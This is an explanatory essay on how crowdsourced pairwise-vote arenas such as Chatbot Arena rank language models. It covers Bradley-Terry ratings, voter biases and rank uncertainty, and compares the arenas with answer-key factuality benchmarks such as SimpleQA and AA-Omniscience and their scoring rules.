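# Crowdsourced pairwise votes on language model answers: what they show about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, compared with static benchmarks

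## How voting on two anonymous answers works, and how it differs from a test with an answer key

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers keep releasing new ones, and anyone who builds, buys or studies them needs a way to tell which is better. For a long time, the usual way was the static benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers score by a fixed rule, usually against reference answers. Since 2023, members of the public have also compared models by voting. A voter writes a prompt, reads the answers from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer. This choice is called a pairwise vote. The prompt, the two answers and the vote are together called a battle, and a public site that collects these votes to rank models is called an arena.

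The largest of these sites is Arena, which LMSYS, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, started in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The group's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes from the first week. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in the paper on the method, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024, with 77 percent of the conversations in English. The site later took the name LMArena. In April 2025 its founders announced a company to run it, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported, and by February 2026 they had shortened the name to Arena.

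When Arena announced its shorter name, it reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. According to Arena (2026), its main text ranking covered 427 models on 22 November 2026 and was based on 9,241,799 votes. All the text votes since 2023 therefore come to less than a sixth of one month's conversations, although the monthly figure also includes images and video. Most conversations never produce a vote that counts. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to companies, including AI labs, so some of the firms it ranks are also its customers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue of that business at $100 million.

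The French government also runs an arena, which opened in October 2024 and uses much the same procedure (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). By February 2026 it had gathered more than 250,000 votes and 600,000 prompts, about 89 percent of them in French. Its founders wanted data on what French speakers prefer, which developers otherwise lack. French made up only 0.16 percent of the text Meta used to train its Llama 2 model, for example.

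### One battle, from prompt to vote

In a battle on Arena, the user types any prompt, such as a bug in a program, a question about a lease or a request for a limerick. Chiang and colleagues supplied no set questions because they wanted prompts that reflect what people use models for. The software then picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without naming the models.

If the first answers don't settle the choice, the user can send a follow-up, and the same two models keep replying until the user votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Few users do this. Conversations in the 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns, and Arena's separate ranking for longer conversations indicates that they produced about one vote in seven in November 2026.

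The user can vote for either answer, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. After each vote it draws a new pair, even if the user stays in the same chat, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena hides the models' names so that people don't vote for a brand, and it ignores votes cast after the names appear. It also has modes in which users choose the models, but votes from those modes don't count toward any public ranking. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it, for instance by mentioning the developer, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing the name of a model or its developer.

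Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than the rest. Chiang and colleagues also favored pairs whose results were still uncertain, since a vote between two closely matched models provides more information than another win by a strong model over a weak one. To keep the extra battles from biasing the ranking, they weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. If Arena shows one pair three times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a third as much.

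Voters are unpaid and take no test. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models, a group that does not represent AI users as a whole. A few users vote without judging the answers, for example by typing "hi" over and over and clicking at random. To detect them, the researchers compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. They tested this method on 25 such users and 25 ordinary ones. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 careless voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

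People can say which of two answers they prefer without a shared grading rubric, whether they are harsh or generous markers. A mark out of ten would in theory carry more information, but tens of thousands of strangers would not use the scale in the same way. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, and Chiang and colleagues saw no practical way to hold so many people to one rubric.

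Voters also decide for themselves what makes an answer better. In *How It Works*, Arena asks them to "decide which answer best fits your needs" and gives no further guidance, such as to check facts, ignore formatting or reward brevity. Elsewhere Arena has told its users, "You decide. Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" In conference slides on the project, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The ranking uses the winner of each vote, with no record of the voter's reason.

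### Factuality, fluency and helpfulness

Three of the reasons a voter might have for preferring an answer matter most for judging what the vote is worth. Factuality is whether the checkable claims in an answer are true. Fluency is whether the answer is grammatical, natural and easy to read. Helpfulness is whether it serves the purpose of the person who asked. An answer that does well on one usually does well on the others, but even with two very short answers, which one is better can depend on the quality being judged.

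Suppose someone asks how high Kilimanjaro is and how long the climb takes. One model writes, "Height 5,895 m. Duration of climb, it depends of route." The other writes, "Kilimanjaro rises 5,985 metres above sea level, and climbers usually need five to nine days to reach the top and come back down."

The clumsy answer wins on factuality because the smooth one swaps two digits of the height, but the smooth answer easily wins on fluency. Helpfulness depends on who is asking. A hiker who wants to know how much time to take off work gets what they need from the smooth answer, since an error of 90 metres doesn't change their plans. Someone writing a pub quiz needs the correct height, so the smooth answer is worse for them than no answer, because they will read out the wrong figure at the quiz.

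A test with an answer key would always mark 5,895 right and 5,985 wrong. On an arena, the hiker and the quiz writer may well vote for different answers without either misjudging their own needs. But the quiz writer can only reward the true height if they know it or look it up. Chiang and colleagues had experts fact-check a sample of battles, which was the first attempt to find out how often voters do this.

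The French arena compar:IA warns in *From votes to a leaderboard* that its ranking reflects its users' subjective preferences and not the accuracy of the responses.

### From votes to ratings

Votes on pairs of answers still have to be turned into a ranking of models. With 427 models there are more than 90,000 possible pairs, and many are never compared. The operators of compar:IA list problems with the obvious method, which is to rank models by the share of battles they win. A model with only three battles, all won, scores 100 percent. A win over a weak opponent counts as much as a win over a strong one. Good models that are mostly matched with each other all drift toward 50 percent.

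Both arenas therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number, its rating, and predicts every battle from the difference between two ratings. If model A has the rating *a* and model B the rating *b*, then on the scale that chess players use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is one half. If A leads by 400 points, the odds are ten to one in its favour.

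Votes can be converted to ratings by solving the formula for the gap between the two ratings. If A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The formula makes the odds equal to 10 to the power of (*a* − *b*)/400, so the gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.5, which is 400 × 0.176, or about 70 points.

The same arithmetic predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, then A leads C by 140. The odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should win about 69 of 100 battles against C. With hundreds of models and millions of votes, the results are never this consistent, so the software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

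Chatbot Arena first used a related method, the Elo system from chess. Elo uses the same curve but adjusts the ratings after every game, so recent games count more. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A language model mostly stays the same after release, and an arena has the full record of battles, so there is little reason to let their order affect the ratings. The December update to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives these reasons for switching to Bradley-Terry, which also produced steadier ratings. Because the new method assumes that a model never changes, LMSYS stopped pooling different versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS was cautious about concluding that GPT-4 had got worse, because the two versions had collected most of their votes in different months, perhaps from different kinds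 of users with different prompts.

Small score gaps at the top of Arena's text ranking mean nearly even odds, and a model more than 200 points behind still wins many votes. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking with 1,527. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493, and the formula converts that 34-point gap to about 55 wins in 100 for the leader. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model that scored 1,305 and costs a fraction as much to run, the leader would still win only about 78 votes in 100.

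Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, and Arena does add 1,000 to bring the numbers into the range familiar from chess. A rating of 1,500 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular share of true answers. If every model began to make twice as many factual errors and people went on choosing between them as before, accuracy scores on a static benchmark would drop but the ratings would stay the same.

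An overall rating is also an average over whatever mix of questions users brought, and it would shift with a different mix. Chiang and colleagues sampled 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo, as an LLM judge (a language model that votes in place of a person), compare the June 2023 GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53 percent of those on movie recommendations, which correspond to gaps of nearly 600 points and about 23 points on the rating scale. Thirty prompts are few, and a machine did the judging, but the difference between topics is too large for either to explain. The Bradley-Terry model can include extra terms, which Arena uses to hold the length and formatting of answers equal, an adjustment it calls style control.

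### How certain a rank is

Sixty wins in 100 battles might be luck. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 percent of the time. For 60 wins in 100, the interval for the true win rate runs from about 50 to 70 percent, which puts A's lead between roughly 3 and 144 rating points. With 6,000 wins in 10,000 battles, the estimated lead is still 70 points, but the interval shrinks to between 63 and 77.

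Arena prints such intervals beside its ratings. In its November 2026 table, where ratings differ by a point or two from those above, the leading model had a rating of 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 1522 ± 5 from 20,779. The runner-up's range falls inside the leader's, so these votes don't show which model people prefer. Ratings from narrower slices of the data are even less certain. In the ranking for longer conversations, the leader had only 605 votes and an interval of ± 25.

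Since November 2025 Arena has used these intervals to give each model a "rank spread", the best and worst place it could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. For example, the Anthropic model in fourth place scores 1507 ± 6, so its interval ends at 1513. The two leaders' intervals begin at 1516 and 1517, so both are clearly ahead of it. The third model's interval begins at 1505, so that model may not be ahead. The Anthropic model's best place is therefore third. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

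A tie vote is different from a tie in the ranking. When a voter presses "tie", LMSYS's method counts the vote as half a win and half a loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. About a quarter of the votes in the November 2026 table are ties, and leaving them out spreads the top models' ratings further apart. In Arena's figures, the gap between the leader and another Google model further down grows from 29 points to 36. Both gaps are valid, but the wider one leaves out voters who had no preference.

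More votes shrink the interval, but only around the preference of the people who vote. If most voters would miss the swapped digits in the height of Kilimanjaro, ten million more votes from similar people would measure very precisely their preference for the smooth answer with the wrong height.

### Fixed or fresh questions, answer key or preference

Chiang and colleagues sort tests of language models, including arenas and benchmarks, into a grid by where the questions come from and how the answers are scored. Questions can be static, meaning every model gets the same fixed set, or live, meaning new ones keep arriving. Scoring can rely on ground truth, such as an answer key or test cases for code, or on human preference, including machine approximations of it.

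| | Known answers | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Fresh questions | Codeforces contests, annual exams | Chatbot Arena |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and GSM-8K consists of school math word problems. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the sensible continuation of a short passage. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval also use fixed prompts, but the prompts are open-ended, and a language model such as GPT-4 judges the answers instead of a person. Codeforces is a website that holds regular programming contests with new problems each time, and a program either passes the tests or fails them.

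Fresh questions guard against contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. Arena estimates that around 70 percent of its prompts each month are new. Scoring by preference allows questions that have no single right answer, such as the request for a limerick. A test with an answer key is cheap, anyone can repeat it with the same result, and its scores don't depend on who the judges are.

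An Arena ranking and an MMLU score differ in both the questions asked and the way answers are scored. If a model does well on MMLU and poorly on Arena, voters may prefer other models' style, they may ask about non-academic subjects, or the MMLU questions may have been in the model's training data. The two results alone cannot show which explanation is right. Separating the effect of voters' preferences from the effect of the questions requires varying only the scoring or only the questions.

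The grid also doesn't show who chooses the preferred answer. In its launch post, LMSYS compared five evaluation methods by where the questions came from and who or what judged the answers. HELM, a well-known suite, took its questions from academic datasets and used a program to score the answers. Alpaca's makers had people judge the early open model's answers to a prepared set of prompts. The makers of Vicuna, another early open model, had GPT-4 both write the questions and judge the answers. Chatbot Arena was the only one of the five in which the person who asked the question also judged the answer.

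## The case for votes: the person who asked knows what would help

The people who build arenas believe the best judge of an answer is the person who asked for it. They reason that most real requests have no single right answer that a researcher could write down in advance. An answer's quality depends on why the person is asking, which the prompt often leaves out. So when askers choose between two answers, they provide information that even an expert outside grader lacks.

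LMSYS made the first part of this argument in its 2024 paper, writing that a definitive answer is hard to establish for many complex tasks and doesn't exist for some. The prompts it had collected averaged about 95 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or perhaps 70 English words, which is too few to say much about a person's circumstances. Arena comes closest to the part about purpose when it explains that it trusts unpaid voters because they contribute "authentic, thoughtful evaluations on their own prompts" out of real interest and can skip the vote if they are unsure.

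The claim about right answers mostly holds up. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. Arena's tags put 8,035 of the prompts under mathematics. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to pick out those with one verifiable answer, which left 2,773, about 2 percent of the whole dataset. Even on Search Arena, the version for models that look things up on the web, only 19.3 percent of prompts were factual lookups. But about 30 percent of the prompts that Jung and colleagues studied concerned software, where running the code often shows whether an answer works. Answers to requests with no single right answer can also be wrong. For example, a three-day plan for Lisbon is wrong if it is built around visiting a museum on a day when it is closed.

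### Two true answers, one of them useless

Suppose a freelance illustrator types, "How do I email a client who is two months late paying me?" One model's answer is that the payment terms on the invoice determine when it is overdue, that she should keep copies of all correspondence, and that many countries have a small claims court for debts of this size. The other model writes a friendly four-sentence email for her to send, in which she suggests that the invoice may have gone astray, attaches it again and asks which day she can expect the money.

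Neither answer contains an error, so a fact-checker has no reason to prefer one. The first is useless to the illustrator because she has known everything in it for years. She gets half her work from this client and doesn't want to sound like a lawyer, but she mentioned neither fact in the prompt. If she had already sent three polite reminders and given up on the client, she might have typed the same words and voted the other way.

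Her vote can reflect much that an accuracy score leaves out, such as whether the draft suits her unstated purpose, is short enough to send, and has a tone that won't offend the client. If she had asked for fewer than 80 words, she would notice a draft of 200. She would also notice if she had to read an answer twice, or if a model declined to help because debts are a legal matter. If she followed up with "a bit firmer, please", she could see whether the model made the tone slightly firmer or added a threat to sue.

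Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) similarly argues that a model can most easily avoid giving false information by making no claims at all, which is "perfectly factual" and "completely useless". Arena expects most people to prefer a long, informative answer that is 90 percent true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true, unless the stakes are extremely high. That is plausible if the false 10 percent is harmless, but readers who don't know which part is false can't judge how high the stakes are.

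An outside grader could judge some of these qualities as well as the asker. A program can count words, and any reader can spot a refusal to answer a harmless question. The asker has the greatest advantage in judging relevance, tone and the amount of detail, because the right standard depends on information the prompt left out. The asker also has a large advantage in long conversations, where they decide what to say next, but most Arena voters stop after one exchange.

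A language model could also stand in for the asker at much lower cost. But Arena (2026) found in September that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70 percent more often than people do. Arena uses automated ratings for new models, but only until it has enough human votes (Arena, 2026).

### What researchers infer from the votes

If the argument is right, people's choices should reflect more than accuracy. Since arenas don't rank models by voters' reasons, researchers have tried to infer those reasons from the answers people chose.

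Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single exchange and ended in a vote for one of the two answers. For each, they asked GPT-4o to list the preferences that could explain the choice. This produced 4,469 different descriptions, which the model grouped into 230 categories. The 21 categories that applied to at least 1 percent of the votes covered more than 89 percent of the descriptions.

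Clarity was the most common category, appearing in 48 percent of the votes, followed by thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent). Conciseness and relevance each appeared in about 15 percent, and most votes had two categories. The mix changed with the subject. Humour and engagement hardly mattered for computer science questions but were common for the arts.

To check these explanations, the researchers recruited 50 paid participants through Prolific. Each saw 20 prompts with both answers, learned which answer had won, and ticked the likely reasons from a list of six options. They ticked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70 percent of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8 percent of the time. So the explanations are plausible to other people, but none of the 50 had cast the votes. They also knew the result, and it is easier to explain a choice afterwards than to predict it. GPT-4o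 can list accuracy as a reason even if the voter didn't check anything.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well votes matched traits of the answers, such as confidence, without asking a model to guess at motives. The researchers took 10,000 English conversations from Arena and had a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Their score multiplies the agreement between labels and votes beyond chance by the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, and it runs from −1 to 1. If one answer is more confident in half of all pairs, and voters choose it in 60 percent of those, the agreement beyond chance is 0.2 and the score is 0.1.

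The highest scores were 0.17 for more structured formatting and 0.16 for being more verbose. Being what Gemini judged more factually correct scored 0.11, and giving more examples and sounding more confident each scored 0.10. Conciseness scored −0.09, an evasive tone −0.07, and admitting uncertainty −0.05. These links are weak, and no single trait explains much of the voting.

Voters' tendency to prefer longer answers seems to conflict with the 15 percent of votes that GPT-4o attributed to conciseness. Both can be true if some people want a full explanation and others want one line, as we would expect from the argument from purpose. An average over thousands of votes then doesn't show that some people wanted shorter answers.

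Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, derived the traits from the answers instead of choosing them in advance. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained a small neural network to break the difference into 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to each pair. A language model described each feature. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length equal. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern only the requests for which the case for votes is strongest.

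On Arena, refusals had the largest effect, lowering the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Findeis and colleagues' data, refusals scored only −0.05, but that score also depends on how often the two answers differ on a trait, so a rare trait scores near zero even if voters react to it strongly. Both results fit the builders' claim that voters punish unhelpful refusals.

But many of the refusals were justified. In the battles where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found models correctly turning down toxic requests, while the other answer often contained unsafe material and voters overwhelmingly chose it. When the researchers reversed votes of this kind and recalculated the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. These voters may have known exactly what they wanted, which would make their votes informative, but that is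 no reason to reward a model for satisfying a harmful purpose.

The preferred tone also depended on the setting. Informal answers did well on Arena, and even flippant jokes helped. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, an informal tone had the largest negative effect of the features that the researchers compared across datasets. This is a good reason not to write a single rubric for tone or assume that the models Arena voters prefer would win elsewhere.

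All of these are correlations, and much of what decides a vote remains unexplained. To see how predictable the choices were, Movva and colleagues trained reward models, which predict people's preferences, on seven datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the reward models averaged 0.766 and predictions from the named features averaged 0.672. The unpredictable part may come from what the builders have in mind, voters' private purposes that no outsider can see. It may also come from carelessness, and no one can separate the two using the votes alone.

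### One button for every reason

Jung and colleagues' data contain signs of both. Two language models graded the responses to mathematics prompts that had a verifiable answer, and they agreed on the correctness of both responses in 2,143 cases. In 67 percent of these, both responses were right, yet voters picked a winner 56 percent of the time, so something other than correctness decided those votes. GPT-5.2 labelled half of the winning responses concise and nearly half elaborate, which again suggests that people wanted different amounts of explanation.

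The same dataset contains more than 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, such as "hi there". The answers were often almost identical, but voters chose a winner in 79 percent of these battles, against about 73 percent across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary. An arbitrary vote counts as much in the rating as one from the illustrator who compared two drafts line by line. If people pick at random, their votes favour no particular model but narrow the gaps between ratings.

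In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked people separately about different reasons for preferring a model. Their project, HUMAINE, is Prolific's own comparison of models. Participants choose a topic, talk to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then name a winner or a tie on task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; trust, ethics and safety; and overall preference.

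The rankings differed from one question to the next. xAI's Grok 3 came second of 28 models for task performance but eighth for communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for the flow of conversation but twelfth for trust. A company that needed a trustworthy model could not separate these strengths on Arena, which records the same vote whether the voter liked the conversation or trusted the answer.

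Participants also found it much harder to pick a winner on trust, which included the reliability of the answers, than to pick an overall winner. They called a tie on trust in 65 percent of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10 percent. So in at least 55 percent of comparisons, they named an overall winner without seeing any difference in trust. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations don't bring out the differences. In both cases, a clear overall preference is poor evidence that people found the winner more reliable.

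### Who votes

Arena (2026) reported in June that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected 82 million votes. Arena considers these users a strength because they include experts whom no data-labelling firm could hire. But the voters are self-selected, and Arena's builders expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers.

The voters' prompts suggest who some of them are. Besides the 30 percent of prompts about software, Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a well-known trick question for language models. People who ask it usually know the answer. They are testing the model, so they don't have the kind of hidden purpose that makes the illustrator's vote valuable.

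Jung and colleagues also worry that, on political questions, a model might rise in the rankings by agreeing with whichever group votes most. Their evidence is thin. They found only 81 battles on political or historical disputes in which just one answer took a side and voters picked a winner. The answer that took a side won 54 percent, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

There is better evidence that different people prefer different models. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues studied more than 100,000 battles from Showdown, an arena run by the data company Scale AI. Profession affected both what people asked and which models they preferred. For instance, scientists and engineers mostly brought problems to solve, while lawyers often wanted help with drafting. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences between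 groups in Arena's own data, measured by how often two groups prefer opposite models in the same pair.

### Narrower, balanced and personal rankings

The simplest reply is to publish more than one ranking. Arena lets readers filter its tables by category, including prompts from experts and prompts associated with particular occupations. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 topics and compared the ranking for each topic with the overall one, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, so the overall table would be a good guide for that topic, but it was 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing, so a buyer who needed a model for that work and read only the main table would have missed them.

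A category ranking still combines votes cast for different reasons, and it doesn't correct for who votes. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues addressed the second problem by recruiting a paid panel of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and weighting the results to match census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. An arena with mostly young voters could therefore produce a ranking that misleads older readers.

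Balanced panels are expensive, and dividing their votes by group soon leaves few for each pair of models. For one analysis, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* divided the HUMAINE votes on 15 models by ethnic group. The largest group had 14,266 votes and the smallest had 1,392, or about 13 for each of the 105 pairs of models. The panel also covers only two countries, and Petrova and colleagues did not balance it by education or income.

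Jung and colleagues went further and let readers set the mix of prompts. Their tool arranges Arena's prompts in a tree of topics. A reader selects the relevant branches, gives some of them extra weight, looks at sample prompts and watches the ranking change. The researchers tested it with ten people who had built or evaluated AI systems. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found Gemini Pro ahead on the topics they needed. Another saw Kimi win every battle in one branch of mathematics education but disregarded the result because there were so few battles. A third, choosing a model for teaching mathematics, discounted one model's trouble with comparing decimals because they thought students could probably do that themselves. The participants used the rankings thoughtfully, but Jung and colleagues didn't measure whether they chose better models as a result.

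Even a personal ranking reflects other people's purposes. The illustrator knows what would help with her own email, but someone who uses the ranking to choose a model relies on her judgement without knowing about her client. Selecting the right topic helps, because people with similar questions often have similar needs. Still, two people with unpaid invoices can want opposite kinds of email.

None of these rankings gives voters knowledge they lacked when they voted. Arena acknowledges that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect factuality. The illustrator can tell at once whether a draft suits her client, but if it quotes a legal rate of interest on late payments, she has to look the figure up, just as the quiz writer has to look up the height of Kilimanjaro.

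## The case for tests with known answers, and how well their scores predict votes

Some questions, such as the legal rate of interest on an unpaid invoice, have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's preference. People who trust static benchmarks argue that someone with time and good sources can establish that answer once, write it into an answer key and check every new model against it. In a voting arena, each voter would have to research the answer again, and the vote doesn't show whether they did.

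Scores on a fixed test also keep their meaning from one year to the next, whereas Arena ratings only compare models with each other. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and its successor gets 60, the successor is better at those questions, and anyone who has the questions can rerun the test to check.

Test designers can also score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. The quiz writer, for example, would have been better off with no height for Kilimanjaro than with a wrong one. Arena voters, by contrast, slightly disfavoured answers that admitted uncertainty, according to Findeis and colleagues' data, perhaps because people who ask a question want an answer.

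### How SimpleQA works

The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. To build it, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked paid writers for short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question needed a single indisputable answer, so writers had to ask "which city" rather than "where". The answer could not change over time, and the writer had to link to a web page that supported it. The writer then looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

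A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed. This left 4,326 questions. As a last check, a third person answered 1,000 of them, and Wei and colleagues used the mismatches to estimate that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty. Reputable sources sometimes contradict each other, for instance on the date when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

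A language model grades each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is graded incorrect, even though it sounds unsure. "I don't know" and advice to look it up both count as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two.

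A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) revised the test in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found that 119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, and questions whose sources had restricted AI companies' use of their pages. They also balanced the topics and types of answer, and dropped or corrected questions on which sources conflicted. Finally, they discarded questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got right, leaving 1,000 questions.

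They also changed how the grader treats numbers. The old grader had marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new answer key gives an acceptable range where one makes sense, usually about 1 percent either way for medium-sized quantities and 5 percent for very large ones. The smooth answer about Kilimanjaro would still fail, because 5,985 metres is 1.5 percent too high.

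### When it pays to guess

With three possible grades, someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. SimpleQA and its successor both combine two percentages: the share of all questions that a model gets right, and the share it gets right among those it attempts. Their main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays nearer the lower figure. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *t* is the share attempted, the second percentage is *c*/*t*, and the formula simplifies to:

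F = 2*c* / (1 + *t*)

Suppose a model can reliably answer 40 of 100 questions and has a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the other 60. If it leaves the 60 blank, *c* and *t* are both 0.4 and the F-score is 57 percent. If it guesses, the F-score rises to 60 percent, even though it gets only 20 more right and 40 wrong.

Under this formula, a guess helps whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score can encourage guessing and described an alternative that avoids this problem, in which a correct answer scores one point, a blank scores zero, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50 percent when *p* is 1 and 90 percent when *p* is 9.

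| Scoring rule | Leaves 60 blank | Guesses all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 40 | 60 |
| F-score | 57 | 60 |
| Right +1, wrong −1 | 40 | 20 |
| Right +1, wrong −9 | 40 | −300 |

The choice matters for real models too. In the results that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F-score, 28.3 and 28.2. But Claude attempted only 35.5 percent of the questions and got about 16 percent of all questions wrong, while Gemini attempted nearly all of them and got 69 percent wrong. If a point had been deducted for each wrong answer, Claude would have scored about 3 and Gemini about −41.

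The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the reader. Nine points may suit a pharmacist, but a wrong guess does little harm to someone brainstorming titles for a quiz round. So even with an answer key to establish what is true, the test's designers still have to judge how much an error hurts.

Credit for declining also makes it harder to tell how much a model has learned. When the research organisation Epoch AI ran its own version of the test using the questions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 Epoch began instructing models not to abstain and retired the old scores. The new scores measure recall more cleanly, but they no longer show whether a model would decline to answer when it should.

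### Where the leading models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a more recent test, deducts a point for each wrong answer. It was written for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent drafts the questions from authoritative sources and repairs vague ones. For example, it added the court and year to a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models are told to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and partly correct answers and blanks count as zero.

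In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. It answered 36 percent of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 31 percent wrong. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, 39 percent, but gave false answers to about half of the questions and scored below zero.

Scores have since risen fast. Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised question set in October 2026, on which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67, with 79 percent of answers correct, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The 12-point difference means that the best model on this test still answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, after being told that it may decline.

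Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Arena's text ranking in November, has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4 percent. This rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model fails to get right, which also include those it answers partly or not at all. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out at more than half. But Gemini's net score is below the top three, so it can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. The quiz writer, who can look up whatever is missing, might well prefer Gemini.

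These questions test memory, but many AI products now search the web. Haas and colleagues found that models with search turned on did almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. Another Google test, FACTS, therefore measures memory and search separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combined four parts: questions to answer from memory, questions to answer with a search tool, questions about images, and long answers that must stick to a supplied document. A single "factuality" score does not show how much a model's results can differ between these parts. GPT-5 mini answered 16 percent of questions correctly from memory and 68 percent with search. OpenAI's o3 was among the better models from memory, at 57 percent, but scored only 36 percent on the documents.

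Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall FACTS score in December 2025, at 68.8 percent (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that by March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 85.6 percent on the search part of the test and 78.9 percent on the memory part. Google wrote the test and its models came first, which is a reason to look at other organizations' tests as well.

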